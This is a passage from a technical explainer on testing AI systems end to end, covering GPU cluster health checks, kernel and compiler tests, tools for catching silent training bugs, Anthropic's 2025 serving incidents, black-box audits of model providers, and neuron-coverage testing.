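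If the ring leaves out chip 3, the total is 33 instead of 36, and if it counts chip 3 twice, the total is 39. If the running total changes from 10 (binary 1010) to 14 (1110) between chips 4 and 5 and the CRC misses the error, every chip receives 40. If the result never reaches chip 6, that chip still holds an old value. The test exposes all of these faults but does not always identify which chip is missing, since 33 could also mean that chips 1 and 2 were both left out. Contributions of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 would distinguish these cases, because each combination of missing chips gives a different total.

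The total is still 36 if two chips' numbers are swapped or if two errors cancel. A test that fills an array with the same number throughout can miss data that arrive in the wrong position. Because small whole numbers add up exactly in any order, the test doesn't reveal the rounding differences that changing the network topology can cause. It may also miss a fault that appears only with a particular pattern of bits or after a long period of heavy traffic.

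A correct total also doesn't show how long the data took or which route they used. In practice, operators measure speed in the same test. Meta's published health check, *check-nccl*, does this with NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. It runs all-reduce and two similar operations, by default on messages from 32 megabytes to a gigabyte, and compares the average bandwidth with limits that the operator sets. In one example in its documentation, a server passes above 250 gigabytes per second, gets a warning between 200 and 250, and fails below 200. With messages this large, a rise in latency hardly affects the measured bandwidth.

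Meta describes the check as a test of both performance and correctness, but a wrong total has no exit code of its own. At most, a wrong total would count as a failed test run, which produces a warning, while low bandwidth can produce a critical alarm. The check also returns "OK" when an operator has switched it off, so anyone who uses its records as evidence needs to know whether it actually ran.

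### Spare parts that hide a fault

A gray failure is a part that has degraded but still appears to work. Spare capacity can cause one by keeping the system running after a fault, which hides the fault. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Amazon's training clusters. When the network card of GPU 5 fails, NCCL sends its data through another GPU's card, typically GPU 0's. An all-reduce still gives the right total and no hardware alarm sounds, but one card now carries twice the traffic. Fixing such a fault cut the time per training step from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds. In a two-month run, the slower steps would waste about two days of every GPU's time.

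Microsoft found a similar problem in its switches, which have more links to the rest of the network than they need. Xiong and colleagues report that up to half of the spare links can fail without any effect. If a switch has four spares, for example, the third failure causes congestion. Repairing one link ends the congestion, but one more failure will bring it back.

In a group of 24 servers with 192 network cards, the team found that some pairs of servers slowed down when all the pairs ran an all-reduce at the same time. Several switches had lost more than half of their spare links. Bandwidth returned to normal only after operators restored at least half of the spare links on every switch involved.

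Spare memory can hide faults too. A100 GPUs have extra rows of memory cells to replace weak ones. Among servers whose GPUs had used spare rows to deal with one to ten correctable errors, 5.6% ran real workloads more slowly than they should, compared with 83.3% of those with more than ten errors.

Another fault went undetected because engineers had tested computation and communication separately. Some servers with A100s matched healthy ones in both matrix multiplication and all-reduce, but slowed down when the GPU ran the two at once, as it does during training. The overlapping traffic interfered in the GPU's L2 cache, a fast memory that both operations use. SuperBench can expose this fault with a test that runs them together.

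### Setting a pass mark without a known answer

A speed test needs a pass mark, but there is no reference for how fast a server should train a model. The specification gives a chip's peak speed, and how close a program gets to it depends on the software and the workload. SuperBench therefore sets its pass marks from speeds measured on the servers.

A test produces many measurements, and SuperBench compares their whole distribution, because an average could hide occasional stalls. For each server, F(x) is the share of measurements at or below x. The distance between two servers is based on the area between their two curves:

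d = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| / max(F₁(x), F₂(x)) dx

Xiong and colleagues scale this to lie between 0 and 1, and define similarity as 1 − d. SuperBench then finds the pass mark in four steps:

1. Find the server whose results are most similar to everyone else's, and use it as the reference.
2. Mark every server as defective whose similarity to the reference is 0.95 or less.
3. Choose a new reference from the remaining servers.
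4. Repeat until no remaining server falls below the limit.

Suppose seven servers reach 201, 200, 199, 192, 188, 150 and 140 gigabytes per second. To keep the arithmetic simple, let similarity be the smaller number divided by the larger. The first reference is 192, and the servers at 150 and 140 fail against it. The server at 188 passes, since 188/192 is 0.98. Removing the two that failed raises the reference to 199, and the server at 188 then fails, since 188/199 is 0.945. Removing that server raises the reference to 200, and the remaining four servers pass.

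In later tests, SuperBench counts only results that are worse than the standard, so an unusually fast server passes. Because the method looks for servers that differ from the majority, it can miss a problem that most of them share. If a bad cable type or a wrong setting slowed most of the servers equally, the slow speed would become the standard.

Microsoft ran SuperBench on more than 3,000 new servers, with over 24,000 A100s in total, before handing them to customers. SuperBench flagged 10.36% of the servers. The table lists some of the tests they failed, and a server could fail more than one.

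| Test | Servers flagged |
|---|---|
| Network card loopback | 6.04% |
| Copies between processor and GPU | 2.03% |
| Training BERT, a language model | 1.59% |
| All-reduce through the network cards of one server | 1.10% |
| Matrix multiplication and all-reduce together | 0.33% |
| All-reduce over NVLink | 0.30% |
| Matrix multiplication alone | 0.23% |

The loopback test alone accounts for more than half of the flagged servers, while slow matrix multiplication accounts for very few. Xiong and colleagues count a server as defective if it fails a test or runs slower than the pass mark, and they have no independent way to check, so the one in ten new servers they flagged were not necessarily all broken. The figures also don't measure how many GPUs would have calculated wrongly at full speed.

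### Too many combinations to test

Testing each server alone does not cover the links between servers, and the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly as servers are added. A ring of n servers can have n! orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), and different orders can use different links. Eight servers have 40,320 orders, and 16 have about 21 trillion. Even if orders that differ only in their starting point count as the same ring, 16 servers can form 1.3 trillion rings, which would take more than 41,000 years to test at one second each. A defective link may slow only some of these rings, so a job can run well on a set of servers one day and badly on the same set the next.

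SuperBench tests pairs instead. N network cards form N(N−1)/2 pairs, and N/2 of them can run at the same time without sharing a card. A round-robin schedule pairs every card with every other card once, so the 28 pairs among eight cards fit into seven rounds of four. The number of rounds still grows with the cluster, so SuperBench also has a quick version. Its first round pairs servers under the same switch, the next pairs servers one layer of switches further apart, and so on. A network with three layers needs three rounds, whatever its size, but this leaves most pairs untested.

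Meta's check offers a similar choice. Its full mode runs two operations on each of the 28 possible pairs among eight servers, for 56 tests. Its quick mode tests each server once, so 16 servers need only eight pairs.

Workloads add more combinations to test. Over three months, 4.7% of the servers in one of Microsoft's clusters ran some workload too slowly. Engineers tried six common workloads on each of these servers and found that 21.5% of them were slow on only one. Each of those would have passed a test suite made up of the other five.

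Running every test before every job would also take too long, so SuperBench selects tests according to risk. A statistical model uses each server's history to estimate the chance p_i that it will cause trouble during the job. The chance that at least one server does is

p = 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p_n)

If each of 100 servers has a 0.1% chance of a problem, the risk p that at least one will have a problem is about 9.5%. SuperBench then checks what share C of past defects a set of tests would have found. If ten servers were defective, and one test found servers 1 and 2 while another found 2, 3 and 4, the two tests together found four of the ten, so C is 0.4. Running both tests would reduce the risk to p(1−C), or 5.7%. SuperBench keeps adding whichever test reduces the risk most per minute of testing, until the risk is below a set limit.

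In a 30-day simulation, this selection took 8 hours of testing per server, compared with 100 hours for the full set. The average time between incidents was 262 hours, compared with 12 hours without tests. The simulation assumed that the full set finds every fault. It also assumed that replacing a server takes an hour if tests have found it faulty, while finding and repairing a fault without tests takes a day and a half. The real benefit could therefore be much smaller.

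Microsoft has published the tests, and Xiong and colleagues say that hardware vendors, including AMD, use them as a standard. The team also tried its pass marks on 144 servers with AMD GPUs.

### Watching for slow machines during training

Tests run before a job can't detect a link that deteriorates during it. Guard, the system that Liu and colleagues built at Amazon, therefore monitors servers during training. It looks for what the team calls grey nodes, servers that pass the standard checks but slow down real work. The team argues that NCCL tests, which often last only a few seconds, are too short to find these servers, and that burn-in mainly checks that arithmetic is correct.

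Guard mainly tracks the time per training step. It also records GPU temperature, clock speed and power, along with the errors and throughput of the network cards. Heat alone can slow a GPU considerably. In one server, a GPU at 50°C ran at 1.93 gigahertz, while another at 77°C had slowed to 1.38 gigahertz to avoid overheating. Guard compares each server with others on the same job, and flags a server only if several of its readings remain abnormal for some time.

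If training has not slowed, Guard keeps the server in the job and monitors it more closely. If training has slowed by about 10%, Guard waits until the program next saves a copy of the model. If it has slowed by 20% or more, Guard immediately restarts the job with a replacement server.

The suspect server then goes through a test of one to two hours. The first part measures the sustained speed of each GPU and the links between them. The second runs the server together with others. Liu and colleagues tried groups of two, four and eight servers, and found that two were enough to expose most communication faults. This is useful because there are many possible combinations of servers, but testing in pairs reveals little about congestion that occurs only when many servers communicate at once.

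Guard wrongly flagged 124 of 1,000 healthy samples and missed 78 of 1,000 degraded ones. At these rates, in a cluster of 1,000 servers with 50 degraded ones, it would flag 46 of the 50 and about 118 healthy servers. Roughly seven in ten flagged servers would be healthy. Partly for this reason, Guard starts with mild repairs that are easy to undo. If a server comes back three times within a week, an engineer marks it for replacement.

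With only NCCL tests and burn-in, Amazon's training used 5% of the GPUs' theoretical peak speed, and the average time to failure was 6.6 hours. With the complete Guard system, these rose to 17% and 16.7 hours. Liu and colleagues measured production jobs over several months, so other changes to the cluster or the training software may have contributed. Guard also evaluates servers by their speed, so a GPU that returns wrong numbers on time would pass.

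## Testing kernels, compilers and model servers

A healthy GPU will carry out the wrong calculation if its software specifies it. Hardware tests can miss such a mistake, so engineers also have to test the software, from the kernels and the compiler up to the training program and the server that answers requests.

### Comparing a kernel with a reference

The usual way to test a kernel is to run it on many inputs, run a slower trusted implementation on the same inputs, and compare the results. The two rarely match bit for bit because they add numbers in different orders, so the tester sets a tolerance. If y is the kernel's result and r is the reference, a common rule accepts y when

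|y − r| ≤ a + b × |r|

Here b is the permitted relative error. The constant a matters when r is close to zero, where a purely relative limit would reject harmless rounding.

A loose tolerance can hide a bug. Suppose a kernel should add up 1,000 ones, but its loop stops one entry early and it returns 999. With b at 1%, the allowed error is about 10, so the kernel passes. A tighter tolerance may not help. Between 512 and 1,024, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 4, so rounding can change a correct total by up to 2, while the bug changes it by only 1. If the kernel stores its total in bfloat16, 999 rounds to 1,000, the correct total. An input that is all 0s except for a 1 in the last entry exposes the bug, because the total should be 1 and the kernel returns 0.

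Testers can also set the tolerance using a kernel they already trust. They compute the answer in high precision, measure how far the trusted bfloat16 kernel is from it, and allow the new kernel perhaps twice that error. This adapts the tolerance to the inputs, but a bug whose effect is smaller than ordinary rounding error still passes.

In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) doubt that any single tolerance can work for a whole model. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the scores for the next token, but the same difference in the loss may come from a serious bug. A tolerance wide enough to prevent false alarms can also hide a gradient that is missing a few rows.

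### Tests that need no known answer

A reference implementation takes work to write, and it may contain the same mistake as the kernel if the same engineer wrote both. In differential testing, engineers run the same program on two systems, such as a CPU and a GPU, or with compiler optimisations on and off. If the results differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one result is wrong, though the test does not identify which.

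Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester runs it on two related inputs and checks that the outputs have the expected relationship. For example, reordering the requests in a model server's batch should reorder the results in the same way.

Suppose a kernel adds up the numbers in each of three requests, [1, 2], [3, 4, 5] and [6], and the server fills the shorter ones with zeros. The correct totals are 3, 12 and 6. Because of a bug, the kernel uses the first request's length, 2, for the whole batch, and returns 3, 7 and 6. A tester who doesn't know the correct totals moves the last request to the front and runs the kernel again. The results should be the same as before but in the new order, 6, 3 and 7. But the first request now has length 1, so the kernel returns 6, 1 and 3, and the test fails.

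The same test would miss a kernel that ignored the last number in every request, because each request would get the same wrong result in any order. A correct system can also give different results when the order changes. In some mixture-of-experts models, each sub-network accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, so moving a request to the back can put some of its tokens over the limit.

Other relations catch different bugs. A request should get the same result whether it runs alone or in a batch, apart from rounding. Doubling every entry of a matrix should exactly double its product with another matrix, because doubling a floating-point number only raises its exponent by 1. That check needs no tolerance as long as the numbers stay within the format's range.

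Compilers need a wider range of tests because they merge and rearrange operations, and a bug may appear only in one combination. Engineers therefore test them with randomly generated programs. Most random combinations of operations are invalid (a matrix with six columns can only multiply one with six rows), so the generator has to choose operations and sizes that fit together. It also has to choose suitable inputs, because if a random network takes the logarithm of a negative number, the result is NaN whether or not the compiler works, and comparing outputs can't reveal a bug.

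The tester then runs each program with and without the compiler's optimisations, or through two different compilers. When the results disagree, engineers remove operations one at a time until they have the smallest program that still shows the difference. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists several tools that use this method, called differential testing, on AI frameworks and compilers, including CRADLE and NNSmith.

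Some differences between the outputs of the original and optimised programs are not bugs. For example, a compiler may simplify (x × 2) / 2 to x. In FP16, whose largest finite value is 65,504, the original program turns 40,000 into infinity, while the simplified one returns 40,000. The optimised result is more accurate, but someone still has to decide whether the compiler should be allowed to change the output.

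### Training programs that run but train badly

Training software is harder to test, because a run takes weeks and nobody knows in advance which weights it should produce. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 errors that had affected training without raising an alarm. User code and training frameworks caused 32% each, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%. Most cases come from public reports with a known cause, so the shares may differ inside a large company.

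One of these errors affected BLOOM-176B, a language model that Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. Several GPUs each held a copy of some small layers. The copies had to stay identical, but a bug clipped large gradients on the first GPU only. Suppose a weight is 1.0, its gradient is 4, and the program subtracts a tenth of the gradient. If clipping reduces the gradient to 1 on the first GPU, that copy becomes 0.9 and the others become 0.6. The loss looked normal, and the bug went unnoticed for 10 days. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model and merged the copies, the loss on test data was 2.7% higher than normal after 2,000 steps and 4.7% higher after 4,000.

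#### TrainCheck: rules learned from working programs

"These copies must be equal" is an invariant, a rule that should hold throughout training. TrainCheck, a tool built by Jiang and colleagues, learns invariants from working programs. It records their function calls and the changes to their weights, proposes rules from general templates, and keeps the ones that fit the records. It also works out when each rule applies. The rule about equal copies covers layers copied across GPUs but not layers divided among them.

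In a test with 20 real errors, TrainCheck detected 18 within one training step. Tools that monitor the loss and similar measures detected two, and a tool that checks matrix shapes detected one. TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs in widely used training libraries. With 100 rules in use, it typically slowed training by less than 2%, although very small programs took up to 1.6 times as long.

Jiang and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 2% when TrainCheck learns from five or six similar programs. Engineers may still have many violations to read through. In one of the six new cases, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, 52 of which were related to the bug.

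TrainCheck's rules also depend on the examples it learns them from. It could not learn to catch one error in a mixture-of-experts model from randomly chosen tutorials, because only one of the 15 available tutorials for that framework trained such a model. It also works only on Python code, so it can't check the inside of a kernel such as FlashAttention.

#### OpGuard: the first bit that differs

OpGuard, which Zhou and colleagues developed at the University of Michigan and ByteDance, compares a suspect training run with a reference run, such as one on an older version of the software. Both runs start from the same saved model and use the same data. Engineers also remove avoidable variation, for example by fixing the order of addition in an all-reduce. OpGuard takes fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of the model's main operations, such as each attention block, and reports the first place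 where the two runs differ by even one bit.

OpGuard deliberately leaves some variation in place, because a kernel whose result depends on which thread finishes first has a bug that OpGuard should expose. ByteDance had such a case on a run with about a thousand GPUs. An alert went off after more than 3,000 steps, and experts spent five days on it without progress. The cause was a seven-year-old bug in a PyTorch kernel that updates the embedding table, which holds the numbers that represent each token. Threads could interfere with one another and corrupt a few values, which at first changed the loss by about 0.00001.

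Engineers at ByteDance used OpGuard on 20 difficult failures. The table gives the times for some of them.

| Cause | Without OpGuard | With OpGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Threads interfering in the embedding kernel | 5 days | 15 minutes |
| Missing synchronisation in an attention kernel | 4 days | 10 minutes |
| Wrong assumption about how data lay in memory | 5 days | 5 minutes |
| Step counter overwritten when training resumed | 3 days | 5 minutes |
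| Defective hardware that sent a token to the wrong sub-network | 14 days | 30 minutes |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the first column gives the time from opening a ticket to proposing a fix, while the second gives the engineers' estimate of how long they spent reading OpGuard's results, apparently without the time for the two runs. But OpGuard clearly helped, since in some of these investigations engineers had been looking in the wrong part of the software for days.

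The 20 failures also suggest that allowing a tolerance makes faults harder to locate. An earlier tool that compares intermediate results with a tolerance flagged 11 of them and left engineers with about 46 kernels to search on average. When Zhou and colleagues gave OpGuard a tolerance of 0.001 and stopped controlling variation between runs, it pinpointed only seven. They made both changes at once, so the tolerance may not explain the whole drop.

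OpGuard makes training take 25 to 45% longer in its usual mode and 80 to 95% longer when it covers every operation, so engineers use these modes mainly after something has gone wrong. A lighter mode adds about 1% to training time and runs continuously. It has found 21 machines with silent corruption that had passed the vendors' health checks.

OpGuard can't find a mistake that both runs share, because their results will match bit for bit. Comparing the training plan with a mathematical definition of the model can reveal such a mistake. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) built TrainVerify, which proves that a plan for dividing a model among many GPUs is mathematically equivalent to the undivided model. The proof doesn't cover the kernels that carry out the plan, so they need other tests.

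#### A reward with the wrong sign

Training code can also calculate correctly but optimize for the wrong goal. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI describe an example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were training a language model to write text that people rated highly, when a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the program rewarded text that people disliked. This would usually have produced gibberish, they write, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for drifting away from natural text, and the output stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

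Nothing in the account suggests a faulty chip or kernel, and the program ran without reporting an error. General rules like those TrainCheck learns, such as "each step must change the weights", would probably have held too. A bit-for-bit comparison with the old code would have shown a difference at the first update, which would have been useful evidence because the researchers had only meant to reorganise the code.

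A much smaller test would also have caught the flipped sign. The tester gives the program two possible answers, each with a probability of 50%, and assigns one a reward of +1 and the other −1. After one training step, the answer with the +1 reward should be more likely. If the sign is flipped, it will be less likely.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

The three bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 arose in serving the model, not in training it. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip (NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), and each needs its own optimisations. The table's third column lists tests that could plausibly have caught each bug.

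| Bug | Where it was | Possible test | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Routing in the model server | Check that each request reaches a server meant for its length | Corrected the routing and planned continuous evaluations on production systems |
| Wrong tokens with high probability | Configuration of the TPU servers | Compare token probabilities for the same prompts on TPUs and GPUs | Undid the change and added tests for unexpected characters |
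| Most probable token missing | Compiler for TPUs | Check at many batch sizes that the most probable token is still a candidate | Undid the change and replaced the faulty operation |

#### The routing error

From 5 August, the routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had repeated problems while others had none.

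The error would have been hard to detect with a benchmark at first. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model normally answers 80% correctly. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about eight questions go to the wrong servers. Even if the model gets all eight wrong, the score falls by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions. A benchmark that runs on a separate test server wouldn't detect the error at all. A direct test of the routing only has to compare each request's length with the type of server that received it, so it doesn't require judging the quality of answers.

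#### The output corruption

The second bug came from a performance optimisation that Anthropic deployed on its TPU servers on 25 August. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It could put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. The new deployment tests check for unexpected characters, so they should catch a repeat of the most visible symptom, but they would miss a wrong English word in an English answer. Comparing token probabilities across the three kinds of chip would cover more cases, although engineers would have to decide how much difference to allow for rounding.

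#### The missing token

The third bug affected how the server chooses a token. The server finds the most probable tokens, keeps enough of them to reach a total probability of, say, 99%, and draws one at random. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for the disappearing token. In late August 2025, engineers fixed what they believed was the cause, the mismatch between number formats, and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug.

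To save time, the server used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method may make mistakes among the least probable of these, which hardly matters. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results. Suppose the next token should be "Paris" 90% of the time, "the" 6% and "Lyon" 4%. If the method wrongly excludes "Paris", the server chooses "the" 60% of the time and "Lyon" 40%.

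The bug's behavior also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's engineers eventually wrote a differential test, a short program that showed the fault on TPUs and gave correct results on CPUs. They replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which had since become fast enough, and moved more of the calculation to FP32.

Even afterwards, Anthropic could not say exactly which models the bug had affected. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) listed Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 on 9 September, and the company added Opus 3 three days later. It said in its 17 September postmortem that it had been unable to reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4.

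Zhou and colleagues describe similar difficulties at ByteDance in 2026. When they replaced OpGuard's normal recording with a version that made the GPUs wait for one another, four of the 20 bugs no longer appeared.

#### Why the evaluations missed them

Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes made the bugs harder to detect, and Anthropic says it also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Releasing changes to a small group of users first didn't expose the bugs either. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made faults harder to reproduce.

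Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and is building tools to investigate complaints while preserving privacy. The company also asks users to keep reporting bad answers, which is sensible, but users can only report a bug after it has been deployed.

### Tokenizers, templates and tool calls

A model server can have correct kernels and still give the model the wrong input. The tokenizer turns text into numbered tokens, and a prompt template adds markers that show where each message begins and ends. The model learned from text in one format. If the server uses a slightly different one, it usually reports no error, because the network accepts any sequence of tokens.

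Tests of these parts can require exact equality. Engineers run the server's tokenizer and the developer's original on the same texts, including unusual ones with emoji, several alphabets or repeated spaces, and check that the token numbers match. If the tokenizer is meant to preserve everything, they can also turn the tokens back into text and check that nothing has changed.

Testers check a chat template by storing the correct token sequence for a few conversations and comparing the server's output with it. This catches small mistakes, such as adding the opening marker twice or omitting the marker that starts the model's reply. The conversations should include awkward cases, such as an empty message or a reply that follows a tool result.

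To use a tool such as a calendar or a search engine, a model writes a request, known as a tool call, in a set format. The server has to find this request in the model's output and pass it on. A schema lists the permitted fields and their types. If a field requires a number and the model writes "three" instead of 3, the request fails. Tests need to check that the server recognises each call, reads every field correctly, and does not treat ordinary text as a call.

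Training has interfaces of this kind too. Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on a bug in the software that prepares images and text for a model called Pixtral. The software returned only the first item of each batch, so the model trained on one example from a batch of eight. TrainCheck caught the bug by comparing the number of items that went in with the number that came out. OpGuard is less suited to such bugs. In one case, a data preparation error changed the input before the first operation that OpGuard could compare.

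Anyone can download Kimi K2, so many providers run it on their own servers. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed the model, tests the tool calls these providers return. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends the same requests to each provider and to Moonshot's own service, then measures how often the two agree on whether to call a tool and how many of the provider's calls fit the tool's schema.

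Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool in 500 cases and a provider does so in 450, with 400 in common. The provider has 50 extra calls and 100 missing ones. A standard measure of agreement, the F1 score, is

2 × 400 / (2 × 400 + 50 + 100) = 0.84

Requiring a perfect score is unrealistic. The model samples its tokens at random, so even Moonshot's own service would sometimes give different results on repeated runs. The schema check can be stricter, because any call that violates the schema is wrong.

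### Checking a provider from outside

Users of a model often have no access to the server that runs it. A provider can save money by quantising the model (storing its weights in fewer bits) or by serving a smaller model under the same name. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for such changes that uses only the model's answers.

The user sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. For every pair of answers, the test counts the positions where the two have the same token. Let S be the average count within the trusted answers, T the average within the provider's answers, and U the average between the two groups. The distance between the groups is

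S + T − 2U

Suppose the trusted copy writes "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the provider's model writes "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Within each group, the two answers match in two positions, so S and T are 2. Between the groups, two of the four pairs match in one position and two in none, so U is 0.5 and the distance is 3. (The published version also rescales the counts.)

To judge whether a distance is large, the test can pool the answers, split them into two groups at random and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

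With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantisation or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at detecting a model running in FP16 instead of FP32. A harder version of the test, which compares characters, detected every swap between models from different families, but only about three in four swaps between some of the Llama models.

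Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They flagged 11. Some differed from Meta's published model as much as a completely different model would. A flag doesn't show what the provider changed, or that the answers are worse, since the distance was only moderately related to accuracy on programming tasks. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the providers, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

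A later method, described in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. The auditor collects many answers to the same prompt from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the provider's answer among them by its probability under the trusted copy. If the provider is serving the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly from top to bottom. If its answers rank near the bottom too often, the provider is probably serving a different model. The auditor needs the trusted copy's token probabilities, so the method suits models that anyone can download.

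All of these tests compare distributions of answers. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks that compare individual tokens. These checks require the provider to use a random seed that the auditor knows, because the same model run with the same seed should make almost the same random choices.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. The method uses five simple prompts, such as asking for a random number, because models differ in which answers they give most often. Suppose 600 of the real model's 1,000 answers are 7, and 20 of the relay's 50 answers are. A standard chi-squared test gives a probability of about 0.005 for a difference at least this large if the models are the same.

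Miao and colleagues then combine the five probabilities p₁ to p₅ by averaging the values of tan(π(½ − p)), which is very large when p is small and zero when p is ½. If one prompt gives 0.005 and the other four give 0.5, the average is about 12.7, which corresponds to a combined probability of 0.025. This is below the usual limit of 0.05, so that one prompt is enough to flag the relay.

An audit takes 250 requests, and it cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the four models that Miao and colleagues priced. For these models, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over the real model and 15 substitutes. It sometimes flagged the real model when the relay had only changed the settings or added instructions. A flag shows that the service behaves differently, but the auditor still has to find out why.

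*AgentProv* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by comparing which tool a model picks when several would do the same job, because a provider's extra instructions may change the wording of an answer without changing the choice of tool. But according to *CertClaim* (2026), extra instructions or different sampling settings may change that choice too. *CertClaim* also objects more generally that earlier tests compare a service with the named model in only one configuration, so an honest provider that changes its configuration can look like one that has swapped the model.

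A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the test. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a relay could send requests that look like an audit to the real model and all others to a cheaper one.

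## Testing inside the trained network

Even when the chips, kernels and server all work correctly, they only run whatever network the training produced. To continue bottom-up verification into the network, engineers would have to test its neurons and layers as components. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

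relu(x) = max(x, 0)

A neuron's arithmetic is easy to check, but it is much harder to check that the neuron plays the right role in the network, because no one specified what that role should be. A programmer who writes a function to sort a list knows beforehand what it should return. Training scores only the network's final output, so the work can be split among the internal neurons in any way that produces a good score.

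A network can divide a computation among its layers in many equally good ways. Suppose one network computes relu(3x) in one layer and multiplies the result by 2 in the next, while another computes relu(6x) and multiplies by 1. Both give the same final answer for every x, but when x is 1, the first network's neuron outputs 3 and the second's outputs 6. A test that stored 3 as the golden reference would wrongly reject the second network.

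Engineers therefore have no ready test oracle for a single neuron, but they can still check whether their tests activate it at all.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. This says little about a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input. (The formula printed in the paper requires this on every input, apparently by mistake.)

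For example, a network with four neurons might give these outputs on three test inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

With t = 0, input A covers neurons 1 and 3, B adds none, and C adds neuron 2, so coverage is 3/4, or 75%. With t = 0.5, only neurons 1 and 2 count, so coverage falls to 50%. Neuron 4 never becomes active, which suggests that the tests are missing something.

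Coverage depends on how training happened to scale the neurons, but not on whether the network answered A, B and C correctly. With t = 5 and x = 1, the neuron that computes relu(6x) counts as covered and the one that computes relu(3x) does not, although the two networks behave identically.

Because coverage can't identify wrong answers, Pei and colleagues combined it with differential testing. Their tool, DeepXplore, takes several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs on which they disagree. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights, DeepXplore adjusts the input to increase the disagreement and activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left for a photo of a road, but steered right, into the guard rail, for a slightly darker version of the same photo.

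DeepXplore found thousands of such errors in 15 networks, and its inputs reached 34.4% higher coverage on average than the same number of random ones. Like other differential tests, it can miss a mistake that all the networks share.

### Whether higher coverage finds more errors

DeepXplore was also searching for disagreement, so these results don't show that coverage helped to find the errors. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued that the search was probably the main reason the errors were found. Adversarial examples are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. The researchers found them throughout the small regions into which coverage measures divide a network's behaviour, while natural inputs were very sparse. A search aimed at errors would therefore succeed whether coverage was high or low.

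Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of coverage more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified standard attack algorithms to reward activating more neurons, then compared the resulting test sets. The sets with higher coverage exposed fewer errors, contained less natural-looking inputs and led the network to favour some classes over others. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also reports a negative result.

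*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a more basic objection. Neurons respond to features the network learned from its training data, so a test set can reach high coverage by having the same biases as that data. If the training photos contained no snow, the network may have no neuron for snow, and full coverage would not require any snowy photos.

Supporters of coverage have mostly responded with better measures. *NPC* (2022) accepts that activating another neuron may not trigger a new decision, and proposes measuring coverage of the paths through the network that determine its decisions. Other recent measures are based on how neurons vary together or which neurons affect which others.

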